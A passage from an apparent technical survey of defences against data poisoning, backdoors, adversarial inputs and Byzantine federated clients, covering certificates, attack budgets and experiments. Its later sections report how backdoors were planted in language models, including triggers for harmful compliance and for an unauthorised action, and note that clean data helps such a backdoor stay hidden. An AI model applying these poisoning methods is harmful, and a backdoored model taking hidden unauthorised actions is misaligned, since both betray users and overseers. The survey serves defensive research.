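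The certificate is also useful if the data has already been poisoned. It covers every dataset within nine changes of the current one. If the adversary made at most nine changes, that includes the clean dataset, and training on it would have given the same answer.

The certificate doesn't show that the attack was that small, and the attack itself can produce a large certificate. Suppose the adversary changes 30 examples, each in a different part whose model would have voted "cat", and turns all 30 votes to "dog". The votes are then 42 for "dog", 7 for "fox" and 1 for "cat", and the designer computes a certificate of 17 changes for the wrong answer. This certificate is valid, since no 17 changes to the poisoned data would alter the label, but the clean data are 30 changes away.

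### The budget returns as a design choice

Neither method takes a budget as input, but the designer has to choose σ or the number of parts before training, and that choice fixes the largest attack that any certificate can cover. For smoothing with 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ, so certifying a radius of 1 requires a σ of at least 0.31. For a vote among k models, the limit is k/2, because even a unanimous vote changes if half of the models switch. Covering the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would take at least 500 separately trained language models.

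Both choices reduce accuracy on clean data. More noise hides features the model needs, and more parts leave each model with fewer examples. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model still has 50 photos. Gosch and colleagues show how much worse the problem is when labels are scarce. They study Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. A graph neural network, which uses the links as well as the text, is about 79% accurate when trained on all the labels, but with 80 parts the vote is only about 40% accurate. With 281 parts, each model has on average four labels for seven subjects.

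Their remedy is to let each model fill in missing labels itself. It first spreads the labels in its own part along citation links to neighbouring papers, then trains on the result and adds its most confident guesses as further labels. Since no model uses another part's labels, a false label still affects only one vote. Filling in labels typically brings accuracy on clean data back to 70–80%. The method relies on linked papers usually sharing a subject, and would need different ways of guessing labels in networks where this doesn't hold.

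Gosch and colleagues also compare their certificates with a trivial alternative, an ordinary network trained to ignore the links. Adding or deleting links cannot affect this network, so a certified accuracy below its accuracy is worthless, however large the budget covered. On Cora-ML, the simple split is less accurate than this network even without an attack.

### How many labels it takes to change one model

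The certificate for the vote among 50 models assumes that one false example is enough to control a model. Many models are harder to change, and Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use this to obtain larger certificates against false labels in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. They calculate how many labels an adversary has to change in each part of the training data to turn that part's vote, then find the set of votes that changes the outcome with the fewest label changes in total.

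For example, suppose five models vote four to one. The adversary has to turn two votes, so the usual certificate covers one changed label. If turning the four winning votes takes 3, 8, 20 and 40 changed labels, turning two of them takes at least 11, so a certificate based on these counts covers ten.

Finding the exact number of training labels an adversary must change to alter a prediction is intractable for most networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that a neural network behaves more like a kernel method, which is much simpler, as its layers become wider. With two classes and a strong enough limit on how closely the model fits the data, the prediction reduces to a vote of the training labels, each weighted by the similarity between its example and the new input. The adversary's best attack is then to change the labels with the largest contributions first, so the designer can count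 how many changes are needed. With more than two classes, the researchers compute upper and lower limits on this number, which mostly coincide in their experiments.

They report the median certificate, meaning the number of changed labels that half of the correct predictions withstand:

| Dataset | Network on each part | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One hidden layer, infinitely wide | 219 labels with 10 parts | 173 labels with 1,000 parts |
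| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One convolutional layer, infinitely wide | 356 labels with 12 parts | 82 labels with 1,200 parts |

Under the usual assumption, splitting the data into ten parts could never certify robustness to more than five changed labels. Splitting it further made these models less robust because each part became easier for the adversary to control. But more parts helped models with a weaker limit on how closely they fit the data, so a designer has to consider the model when choosing the number of parts.

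Without any split, a related model on CIFAR-10 still has some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set. But the certificates assume that the adversary changes only labels. The networks take as input features that another network extracted from the unlabelled photos, and the certificates don't cover tampering with those photos. The calculation is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from the infinite-width output shrinks on the order of (ln w)/√w, with high probability.

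### Following the adversary through training

Abstract gradient training certifies a single ordinary network of finite width. It tracks a range for every weight in the network:

1. Begin with the initial weights, which the designer knows exactly.
2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient it could produce, given the current ranges. (The gradient is the direction and size of the correction that the example makes to the weights.)
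3. Assume that the adversary controls m examples in the batch, and give those the most harmful gradients the budget allows.
4. Update the range of each weight, and repeat for the remaining batches.

The final ranges contain every model that the adversary could have produced. A prediction is stable if the lowest possible score of its class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

The ranges also contain many models that no attack could produce, because the calculation treats each weight separately and its overestimates accumulate from batch to batch. The method is *sound*, meaning every certificate it issues is valid, but *incomplete*, meaning it can fail to certify a prediction that no attack could change.

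Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues measured how loose the ranges were on an artificial problem with 128 training points and a ten-weight model, where the adversary could change one label. Simple ranges took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 340. An exact calculation over all of training reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

Larger tests used the simple ranges:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** With the images reduced to 32 features and an adversary who changes labels, the method took a few seconds. A vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours but certified more in every test.
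- **Household electricity use.** For a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, the method still gave a meaningful limit on the error when the adversary could alter every training record by a small amount. Wider or deeper networks had weaker guarantees, while larger batches helped because they diluted a fixed number of false records.
- **Retinal scans (OCTMNIST).** The network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. After training it on trusted scans, the researchers retrained only its last layer on batches of 6,000, half of which showed a rarer condition and might be false. The adversary had to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch before the certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the model had before retraining.

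The comparison in the retinal test is a practical way to use a certificate. A hospital that trusts its old model is guaranteed to benefit from the new scans as long as fewer than 600 per batch are mislabelled. With 600 or more, it may still benefit, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. If the adversary alters the images instead of the labels, changing about 500 of them by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel removes the guarantee.

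*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranges with an exact search. It writes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the adversary changes it, and the sum of these variables can be at most m. The solver then searches for the attack that causes the most errors.

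As it runs, the solver tracks the damage from the best attack it has found and a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack. If the two become equal, that value is the exact worst case. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

So far this works only for very small problems. The three datasets tested had between 80 and 320 training points, and every model had a single linear layer. With 100 training points, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were changed. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Even so, the earlier incomplete methods could not guarantee any accuracy on any of these datasets.

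Both methods that follow the training steps assume a fixed starting point and data order. If the designer retrains with a different random seed, the old certificate doesn't apply to the new model, even if nothing else has changed.

### Backdoors have two budgets

A certificate against backdoors has to cover the number of poisoned examples m and the trigger size r together, because a prediction that is robust to either one alone may not be robust to both.

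One approach combines the two methods described above. Suppose 100 models, each trained on its own part of the data, label noisy copies of an input with σ = 0.5, and 90% of all the labels agree. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a formula from which the largest certified trigger follows:

| Changed training examples | Largest certified trigger |
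|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 |

With ten changed examples, the adversary can control ten models that had always given the top label. That leaves the label with 80 of the 90 remaining votes, and it needs more than 50 to win. The certificate therefore holds until the trigger lowers the label's share among the untouched models from 80/90 to 50/90, a drop that the smoothing formula converts into a distance of 0.54. The certificate is a curve in the plane of m and r, so a designer who is unsure of both budgets can see how much raising one lowers the certified value of the other.

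The same work certifies models trained with differential privacy, a technique developed to keep personal data secret. In each training step, the designer draws a random batch, shrinks any example's gradient longer than a set length, and adds random noise to the result. This limits each example's influence on the model. The privacy guarantee limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome, so it also limits how much an adversary with m records can change a prediction.

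The tests used ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new analysis certified more than the earlier method for this type of training. It also revealed an error in the earlier method, which had not accounted for how an adversary's influence on each training step grows with the number of examples it controls. A mistake in the proof makes a certificate unreliable and is as hard to notice from the output as a wrong budget.

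*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) divides the budget further, with separate limits on the number of changed training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the size of the trigger. The method trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with added noise. It then bounds several *f*-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, to limit how far the attack can change the distribution of the models' votes.

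Total variation distance is one such measure, and it can be calculated by hand. Suppose each model trains on 50 examples drawn at random from 10,000, and the adversary has altered 100 of the 10,000. About 60.5% of the samples then contain no altered example. If one altered example can control a model, the attack can change up to 39.5% of the votes, so the winning label needs a lead of 79 percentage points.

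Adding noise with σ = 0.5 helps if each alteration is small. The noise partly hides alterations of at most 1 in Euclidean distance, which lowers the required lead to 57 points. For alterations of up to 2, the required lead is 76 points, almost as high as without noise. On MNIST with the same σ, Rose and Oprea also found that limiting the alterations to 1 increased the certificates substantially, but a limit of 2 was hardly better than no limit. The designer would need more noise to benefit from a larger limit, and adding more noise eventually makes the images unrecognisable.

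Their main backdoor result uses 10,000 models trained to distinguish ones from sevens in MNIST. The adversary could alter the poisoned training images and the test image by up to 1, without changing labels. With 2% of the training images poisoned, certified accuracy was still over 45%, whereas that of an older method, which adds noise but trains every model on all the data, fell to zero beyond 0.5%. However, a rule that always answers "one" would be right about half the time under any attack, so a certified accuracy near 45% is no better than this trivial rule's guarantee, although the trained models are far more accurate when nobody attacks.

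Label noise helped only in the two-class problems. An image keeps much of its information when every pixel is slightly wrong, but a wrong label removes the only indication of what the model should learn from that image.

### Guaranteeing the right answer

None of these certificates guarantees that a new prediction is correct. *Robustly reliable learners*, which Balcan, Blum and colleagues introduced in 2022, do so under the extra assumption that some rule in a chosen class labels all honest data correctly. They return a number with each predicted label, and the label is correct if the adversary corrupted at most that many training examples.

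Suppose an engineer has tested 100 identical beams, one at each whole-tonne load from 1 to 100 tonnes. According to the records, the beams held at loads up to 60 tonnes and broke at every higher load. The engineer assumes that such beams always hold below some fixed load and always break above it, but some of the records may be false.

If a beam would break under 40.5 tonnes, so would every beam with a heavier load, and all 20 records of beams holding 41 to 60 tonnes would be false. The learner therefore answers "holds" with a budget of 19, meaning the answer is correct as long as no more than 19 records are false. For 55.5 tonnes, only five records would have to be false, so the budget is 4. For 60.5 tonnes, no record rules out either answer, so the learner can't guarantee one even if all the records are true.

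Given any class of rules, the learner takes each possible label for the new input and finds the fewest training examples that a rule assigning that label must contradict. It returns the label with the smallest number. The budget attached to this prediction is one less than the next smallest number, because any other label would require more corruption than that. The smallest number is also a lower bound on how many training examples are false, so if even the best rule contradicts three, at least three must be false.

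As with the other certificates, the engineer still has to judge whether someone could have falsified 20 records. The guarantee also fails if the class of rules is wrong, for instance if one beam had a hidden crack and really did break at 30 tonnes. Finding the best rule for each label is easy for a single threshold but generally intractable for neural networks.

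## Experiments with a defence set to the wrong budget

Many defences have no certificate, so the designer trains the model with an assumed budget and then attacks it to test its robustness. When the attack uses a different budget, the experiment measures how much the wrong assumption harms performance, at least against that attack.

### Training at one radius, attacking at another

Adversarial training is the most common defence of this kind against attacks on inputs. For each training photo, the program does the following:

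1. Start from the photo, or from a random point within the assumed radius β of it.
2. Work out how a small change to each pixel value would affect the model's loss, and move every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is now more than β from the original, replace it with the nearest point that is within β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times, then adjust the model's weights to lower its loss on the altered photo.

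Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, point out that the loop works in principle for any measure of distance. For photos, the usual measure is the largest change to any single colour value. The usual β for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model that helps to explain what the radius does. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature averages +1 or −1 to match the class, and many weak features average only +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose there are 300 weak features and every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and takes the sign of the sum. Without an attack, it should use all the features, because the 300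 weak ones together are strong evidence of the class. But an adversary who can move each feature by 0.2 can shift the average of every weak feature in class +1 from +0.1 to −0.1.

For an assumed radius β, the best weight for each feature is proportional to the size of its average minus β, or zero if that is negative. The accuracies then work out as follows:

| Training radius β | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.20 |
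|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 55% | 4% |
| 0.10 or more (below 1) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The classifier trained at 0.05 still does well at a radius of 0.10, but its accuracy collapses beyond that. Training at 0.10 protects the classifier well beyond 0.10, because it stops using the weak features entirely. The designer here only needs a training radius large enough to rule out these fragile features, and doesn't have to know the adversary's exact radius.

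Robustness lowers accuracy more on real photos because they have no single feature that is almost sufficient. Tao and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, it correctly labelled 94.2% of untouched test photos, but none after a 20-step attack at radius 8/255. After adversarial training at that radius, the figures were 82.2% and 50.6%. Wrongly assuming a radius of zero therefore lost 50.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 12 for wrongly assuming 8/255.

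### Gaps inside the assumed radius

A defence trained for too large a radius should in theory also withstand smaller attacks, but in practice it can fail against them if training covered only part of the region within that radius.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 ten times for every photo is slow, so faster methods take one large step instead. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained with single steps of a fixed 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high when they moved photos by 6/255 along the direction used in training, but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to handle the points used in training but had become unreliable between them.

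When this happens, accuracy under a multi-step attack falls to nearly zero, often within a few passes through the data. Accuracy under the single-step attack rises at the same time and can exceed accuracy on untouched photos. A designer who tests only with the attack used in training would therefore think the model had improved.

One remedy is to vary the step size. The SORA method estimates how sharply the loss curves, using gradients that training already computes, and takes shorter steps where the curvature is strong. It then draws a random step between zero and that length for each colour value. Teymourian and colleagues also cite a method that sets the step size for each example according to how closely the random starting noise matches the direction of the gradient.

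The experiments compared SORA with other single-step methods on PathMNIST, which contains medical images, and ImageNet-100, which contains larger photos in 100 classes. The attack was AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, at a radius of 8/255. Each table cell gives accuracy on untouched images, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
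| Fixed single step | 36.5%, 0.4% | 16.0%, 0.0% |
| Larger random start (N-FGSM) | 74.9%, 1.9% | 49.4%, 15.5% |
| Penalty on abnormal altered images (AAER) | 81.4%, 1.9% | 48.3%, 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9%, 35.5% | 57.3%, 18.6% |

The two middle methods did reasonably well on ImageNet-100 but had almost no robustness on PathMNIST, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

Tests by Teymourian and colleagues suggest that adapting the step to the curvature matters more than drawing it at random, although the researchers stress the value of varied steps. Removing the random draw barely changed accuracy on PathMNIST under a ten-step attack, from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptation lowered it to 17.2%.

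SORA can also train on changes larger than its stated radius of 8/255. Its random start can move a colour value by up to 8/255 and its step can move it by up to another 16/255, after which the algorithm checks only that the result is a valid brightness. Some training changes can therefore reach 24/255, three times the radius at which the researchers tested the model. Anyone comparing two models "trained at 8/255" should check whether both stayed within that radius.

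### Changes the designer did not train for

Shifting a photo one pixel to the right can greatly change many colour values, although the picture looks the same. Wong and colleagues measure such changes by the Wasserstein distance introduced earlier, with brightness in place of probability. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change by the usual measure but can be a large one by Wasserstein distance.

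Their attack on CIFAR-10 had a budget of 0.1, enough to move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel. It had these effects:

| Model | Untouched photos | Under the Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified training against changes to each colour value | 66% | 61% |
| Adversarial training against the Wasserstein attack | 80.7% | 76% |

Training against the wrong kind of change still helped a great deal, since the attack lowered the certified model's accuracy by only five points. But that model started from a much lower accuracy, and the model trained for the right kind of change was more accurate both with and without the attack. Wong and colleagues concluded that some, but not all, robustness carries over to the new attack. The certified model's 61% accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness to such changes, because its certificates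 don't cover them and a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

### Suspecting too many clients, or too few

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, every client downloads the model, trains it on its own data and sends the changed weights to a server, which combines them into a new model. A Byzantine client can send arbitrary weights.

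A common defence applies the trimmed mean to each weight separately. If the server assumes β Byzantine clients among n, it discards the β largest and β smallest values and averages the other n−2β.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that assuming too few Byzantine clients can make training diverge. Assuming too many keeps the error bounded, but no method can then avoid some loss of performance.

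Overestimating the number of Byzantine clients can cause error even when every client is honest. Suppose twelve clients send 0 and four send 1. A server that has to tolerate four Byzantine clients must allow for the possibility that all the ones are false. The guarantee Chen and colleagues use limits the squared error to a multiple of the honest clients' variance. If only the twelve clients that sent 0 are honest, that variance is zero, so the server must output exactly 0. But if all 16 clients are honest, the correct average is 0.25, and the server has ignored a quarter of them.

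With f Byzantine clients and an assumed number β of at least f, the same argument shows that the multiple can't be smaller than

$$\frac{\beta}{n-f-\beta}$$

For 16 clients of whom four are Byzantine, the limit is 0.5 if the server assumes four and 1.4 if it assumes seven. If none are Byzantine, the limit is zero if the server assumes none and 0.78 if it assumes seven. Chen and colleagues also give a method that comes within a factor of 84 of this limit, so the formula has the right form even though the constant is large. The error that remains after long training follows the same formula, multiplied by a measure of how much the honest clients' data differ.

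They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network and 16 clients, each holding 3,125 photos. In one setting, all clients had a similar mix of classes. In another, a client might have many photos of some classes and hardly any of others. Either no client was Byzantine, or four were and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model, where guessing would score 10%.

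| Assumed number β | None Byzantine, similar data | None Byzantine, uneven data | Four Byzantine, similar data | Four Byzantine, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 62.3% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 47.3% | 75.8% | 49.8% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Underestimating the number of Byzantine clients by one ruined the model in both settings. Assuming seven Byzantine clients when there were none lowered the model's score by 2.4 points with similar data and by 22.2 points with uneven data. The drop was larger with uneven data because the values that the server discards as extreme often come from honest clients with unusual photos.

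With β = 7, the server keeps only the two middle values of each weight, so the trimmed mean is the median. A team that uses the median to avoid choosing β therefore gets the losses shown in the bottom row.

One result suggests the attack was mild. With uneven data and β = 4, the model was more accurate with four Byzantine clients than with none, although in theory the worst case is harder with four. Random noise tends to produce extreme values, so the server probably discarded many of the false values and kept more of the honest ones.

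### A rule that always assumes almost half

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, analysed the Huber aggregation rule and their own truncated rule. Under the Huber rule, an update's pull on the result grows with its distance from the result up to a threshold, then stays constant. The truncated rule gives no weight to updates beyond the threshold.

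The assumed number of Byzantine clients, β, sets the threshold. Once the current estimate is near the honest average, the threshold is about √((n−β)/β) times the typical spread of honest updates, where n is the number of clients. With 20 clients, this is 1.7 times the spread if β is 5 and 1.1 times if β is 9. A server that assumes more Byzantine clients therefore limits or discards more honest updates.

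Wang and colleagues prove that both rules remain robust if β is too high, provided it is below half the clients, but that the error bound grows with β. Their general formula multiplies the variance of honest updates by about 7.5 when five of 20 clients are suspected, and by about 359 when nine are.

In experiments, however, Wang and colleagues' truncated rule was about as accurate with the highest permitted β as with the true number. They therefore suggest always setting β just under half, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend overestimating as little as possible. The experiments used different aggregation rules, so each recommendation may suit the rule it was tested on. Wang and colleagues did not report the same test for the Huber rule. A team whose clients hold very different data should try both settings before following their suggestion.

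Wang and colleagues' results also show that a comparison of aggregation rules depends heavily on which attacks are tested. They trained a model on handwritten digits using seven aggregation rules, with five Byzantine clients among 20. When the Byzantine clients sent random noise, all seven rules scored between 94% and 97%. When those clients reversed the sign of their updates, the Huber rule scored 9.8%, which is no better than guessing, while the truncated rule scored 95.8%. Distant updates keep some influence under the Huber rule, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to this influence building up from round to round.

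Chen and colleagues tested only random noise as an attack, so their figures for servers that assumed enough Byzantine clients may be too optimistic. Servers that assumed too few would still collapse under a stronger attack.

The strength of an attack matters as well as its type. In one attack, Byzantine clients send a multiple of the average honest update. Earlier experiments used a multiple of 0.1, which even a plain average withstands. Wang and colleagues used a multiple of 9, with five Byzantine clients out of 20, and the Huber rule then averaged only 32% accuracy, with very large differences between runs. Both versions of the attack had the same number of Byzantine clients, so a budget that counts only clients does not account for the attack's strength.

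### Training at twice the radius

So far, the training photos were clean. Suppose now that an adversary can move every training photo by up to r, leaving the labels correct, and can later move every test photo by up to r. Tao and colleagues show that adversarial training at radius r may then give no robustness at r.

In the model with one strong and 300 weak features, an adversary with r = 0.2 moves every training feature by 0.2 towards its own class, so the strong feature averages 1.2 and the weak ones 0.3. Training at radius 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each average, which cancels the shift and gives weights proportional to 1 and 0.1. Training on clean data without a defence gives the same weights, and the accuracy of that classifier at r = 0.2 was 0.05%. Training at radius 0.3 or more removes the weak features again and restores the accuracy to 99.2%.

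In this example a training radius of 0.3 is enough, but the designer may not know how strong the fragile features are. A radius of 2r is enough for any data. Suppose the adversary has moved a training photo x by p, whose length is at most r. Any point within r of the original photo is at most 2r from the moved one, because the two distances add up to at most 2r. The worst loss within 2r of the moved photo is therefore at least as high as the worst loss within r of the original:

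$$\max_{\|u\|\le 2r}\mathrm{loss}(x+p+u)\;\ge\;\max_{\|v\|\le r}\mathrm{loss}(x+v)$$

For the most harmful v, setting u = v − p and summing over all training photos shows that a low training loss at radius 2r on the moved data guarantees an equally low loss at radius r on the clean training data. By the same argument, if the adversary can move training photos by s and test photos by r, the designer needs a training radius of r + s.

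The theorem doesn't guarantee that training at 2r will achieve a low loss, and a low loss becomes harder to achieve as the radius grows. It also covers only the training photos, so accuracy on new photos still depends on how well the model generalises.

On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues moved the training photos by up to 8/255 and tested the models with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training photos | Training radius | Untouched test photos | Under attack |
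|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Moved | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Moved | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

Tampering with the training photos lowered accuracy under attack by more than 11 points, and using the larger training radius recovered all of it. A designer who measured accuracy only on untouched photos would have missed the problem, because the tampering raised that accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1%.

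The radius given by the theorem is 2r, or 16/255 here. Tao and colleagues tried radii between 8/255 and 16/255 with three variants of adversarial training and got the best results at 12/255 or 14/255. They therefore recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times r in practice. However, they tested only one way of altering the photos, using a model trained at only 2/255. An adversary who expected training at 14/255 might alter them differently, but the argument for 2r holds whatever the adversary does.

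A designer who tested only four older ways of tampering would have wrongly concluded that adversarial training at 8/255 was enough. These attacks look severe because they cut accuracy to between 9% and 23% under ordinary training. But with adversarial training at 8/255, accuracy under attack was between 44.8% and 47.3%, close to the figure for clean data.

The adversary also has to alter most of the photos to do much damage. When 40% stayed clean, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 47.0%, compared with 37.6% when all were altered and 50.6% when none were. Training on only the clean 40% gave 45.0%, slightly worse than training on all the photos.

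### Which mistake costs more

When an attack does occur, setting the budget too low usually does far more harm than setting it too high. With four Byzantine clients and similar data across clients, assuming three Byzantine clients instead of four lowered accuracy by 50 points, while assuming five barely lowered it. With uneven data, the losses were 43 and 5 points, respectively.

Often nobody attacks, and then the defence only lowers accuracy. If the defence loses *a* points of accuracy without an attack and gains *b* points with one, it raises average accuracy when the probability of an attack is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

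| Defence | Loss without attack | Gain under attack | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean for four clients, similar data | 2.3 points | 65.8 points | 3% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 12.1 points | 50.6 points | 19% |
| Trimmed mean for four clients, uneven data | 17.1 points | 44.6 points | 28% |

For photos, the probability is the share of inputs that an adversary alters. The calculation treats every error as equally damaging. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even probability in the last row falls from 28% to about 4%.

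Weak attacks distort this comparison too, by making the defence look more useful than it is. If a stronger attack cut the accuracy of the trimmed mean on uneven data from 54.6% to 40%, the gain would shrink to 30 points and the break-even probability would rise to 36%. The loss without an attack is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on the experimenters finding a strong attack.

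## Experiments on poisoning: the number of poisoned examples or their share

An adversary's budget for poisoning training data can be stated as a number of poisoned examples, m, or as their share of the dataset, ε. The two are interchangeable when the dataset's size is fixed, since 250 examples out of 100,000 are 0.25%, but not when the dataset grows. If an attack's success depends on the share, the adversary needs ten times as many poisoned examples for a dataset ten times as large, so larger datasets are safer. If it depends on the number, the extra data offer no protection and give the adversary more places to plant the same examples.

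To find out which unit is right, an experimenter has to hold the poison fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

### Seventy-two language models

Souly and colleagues ran the largest such experiment so far. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training text ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. They repeated each case with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

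The researchers measured the effect of the gibberish backdoor described earlier by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100.

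The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The attack failed with 100 of them in the smallest training text, where they made up 0.0028% of the text, but succeeded with 250 in the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. The successful attack used a share 17 times smaller, which is especially hard to reconcile with a budget stated as a share.

Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents. By then, the largest models had processed far more clean text.

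Training 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other conditions by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples processed so far. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and putting many poisoned examples in one batch results in fewer such updates. If so, the number of poisoned examples predicts success mainly because they are spread thinly in a huge dataset, with rarely more than one per batch.

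### Fine-tuning: the same unit, different numbers

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little as they varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also taught the language switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

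For Llama, they fitted a formula to the success rate with m poisoned examples among n:

$$\text{success}\;\approx\;0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3. Three or four more poisoned examples offset this increase, because each multiplies the exponent by 0.86. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well. For the resumed training of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best formula didn't contain n.

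The required count does, however, depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the count fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold. The count also depends on the behaviour being taught. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to take an unauthorised action whenever a hidden condition held. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered cases. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common only from about 1,000.

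Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the count decides whether the backdoor installs, and that the share shows no steady trend. Their own figures are less clear-cut:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs in which the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Above 65% | 4 of 4 |

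The backdoor installed more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, apart from one dip that could easily be chance. We would expect this even if only the count mattered, because runs with a high share usually had a high count too. The informative runs are those with a high share but a low count, or the reverse. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor did not install even when they made up almost half of the data. It did install in two runs with a share between 15% and 25%, which can have contained at most 1,060 poisoned examples, given the limit of 3,181 clean ones.

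This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but training length may explain part of the difference. Every run went through its data twice, so runs with little clean data also had fewer weight updates. The threshold isn't sharp. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

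The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Without the trigger, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the unauthorised action in at most 2% of cases when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An adversary who wants to avoid detection therefore benefits from clean data in the training set.

### Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

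Adding clean data can even make a failed poisoning attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples that linked a trigger to answering in German, but the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task to the same poisoned examples, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

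Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. A higher share of poisoned examples was not always more dangerous. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate was zero when none were poisoned, peaked at 59% when 30% were, and fell back to zero when all were.

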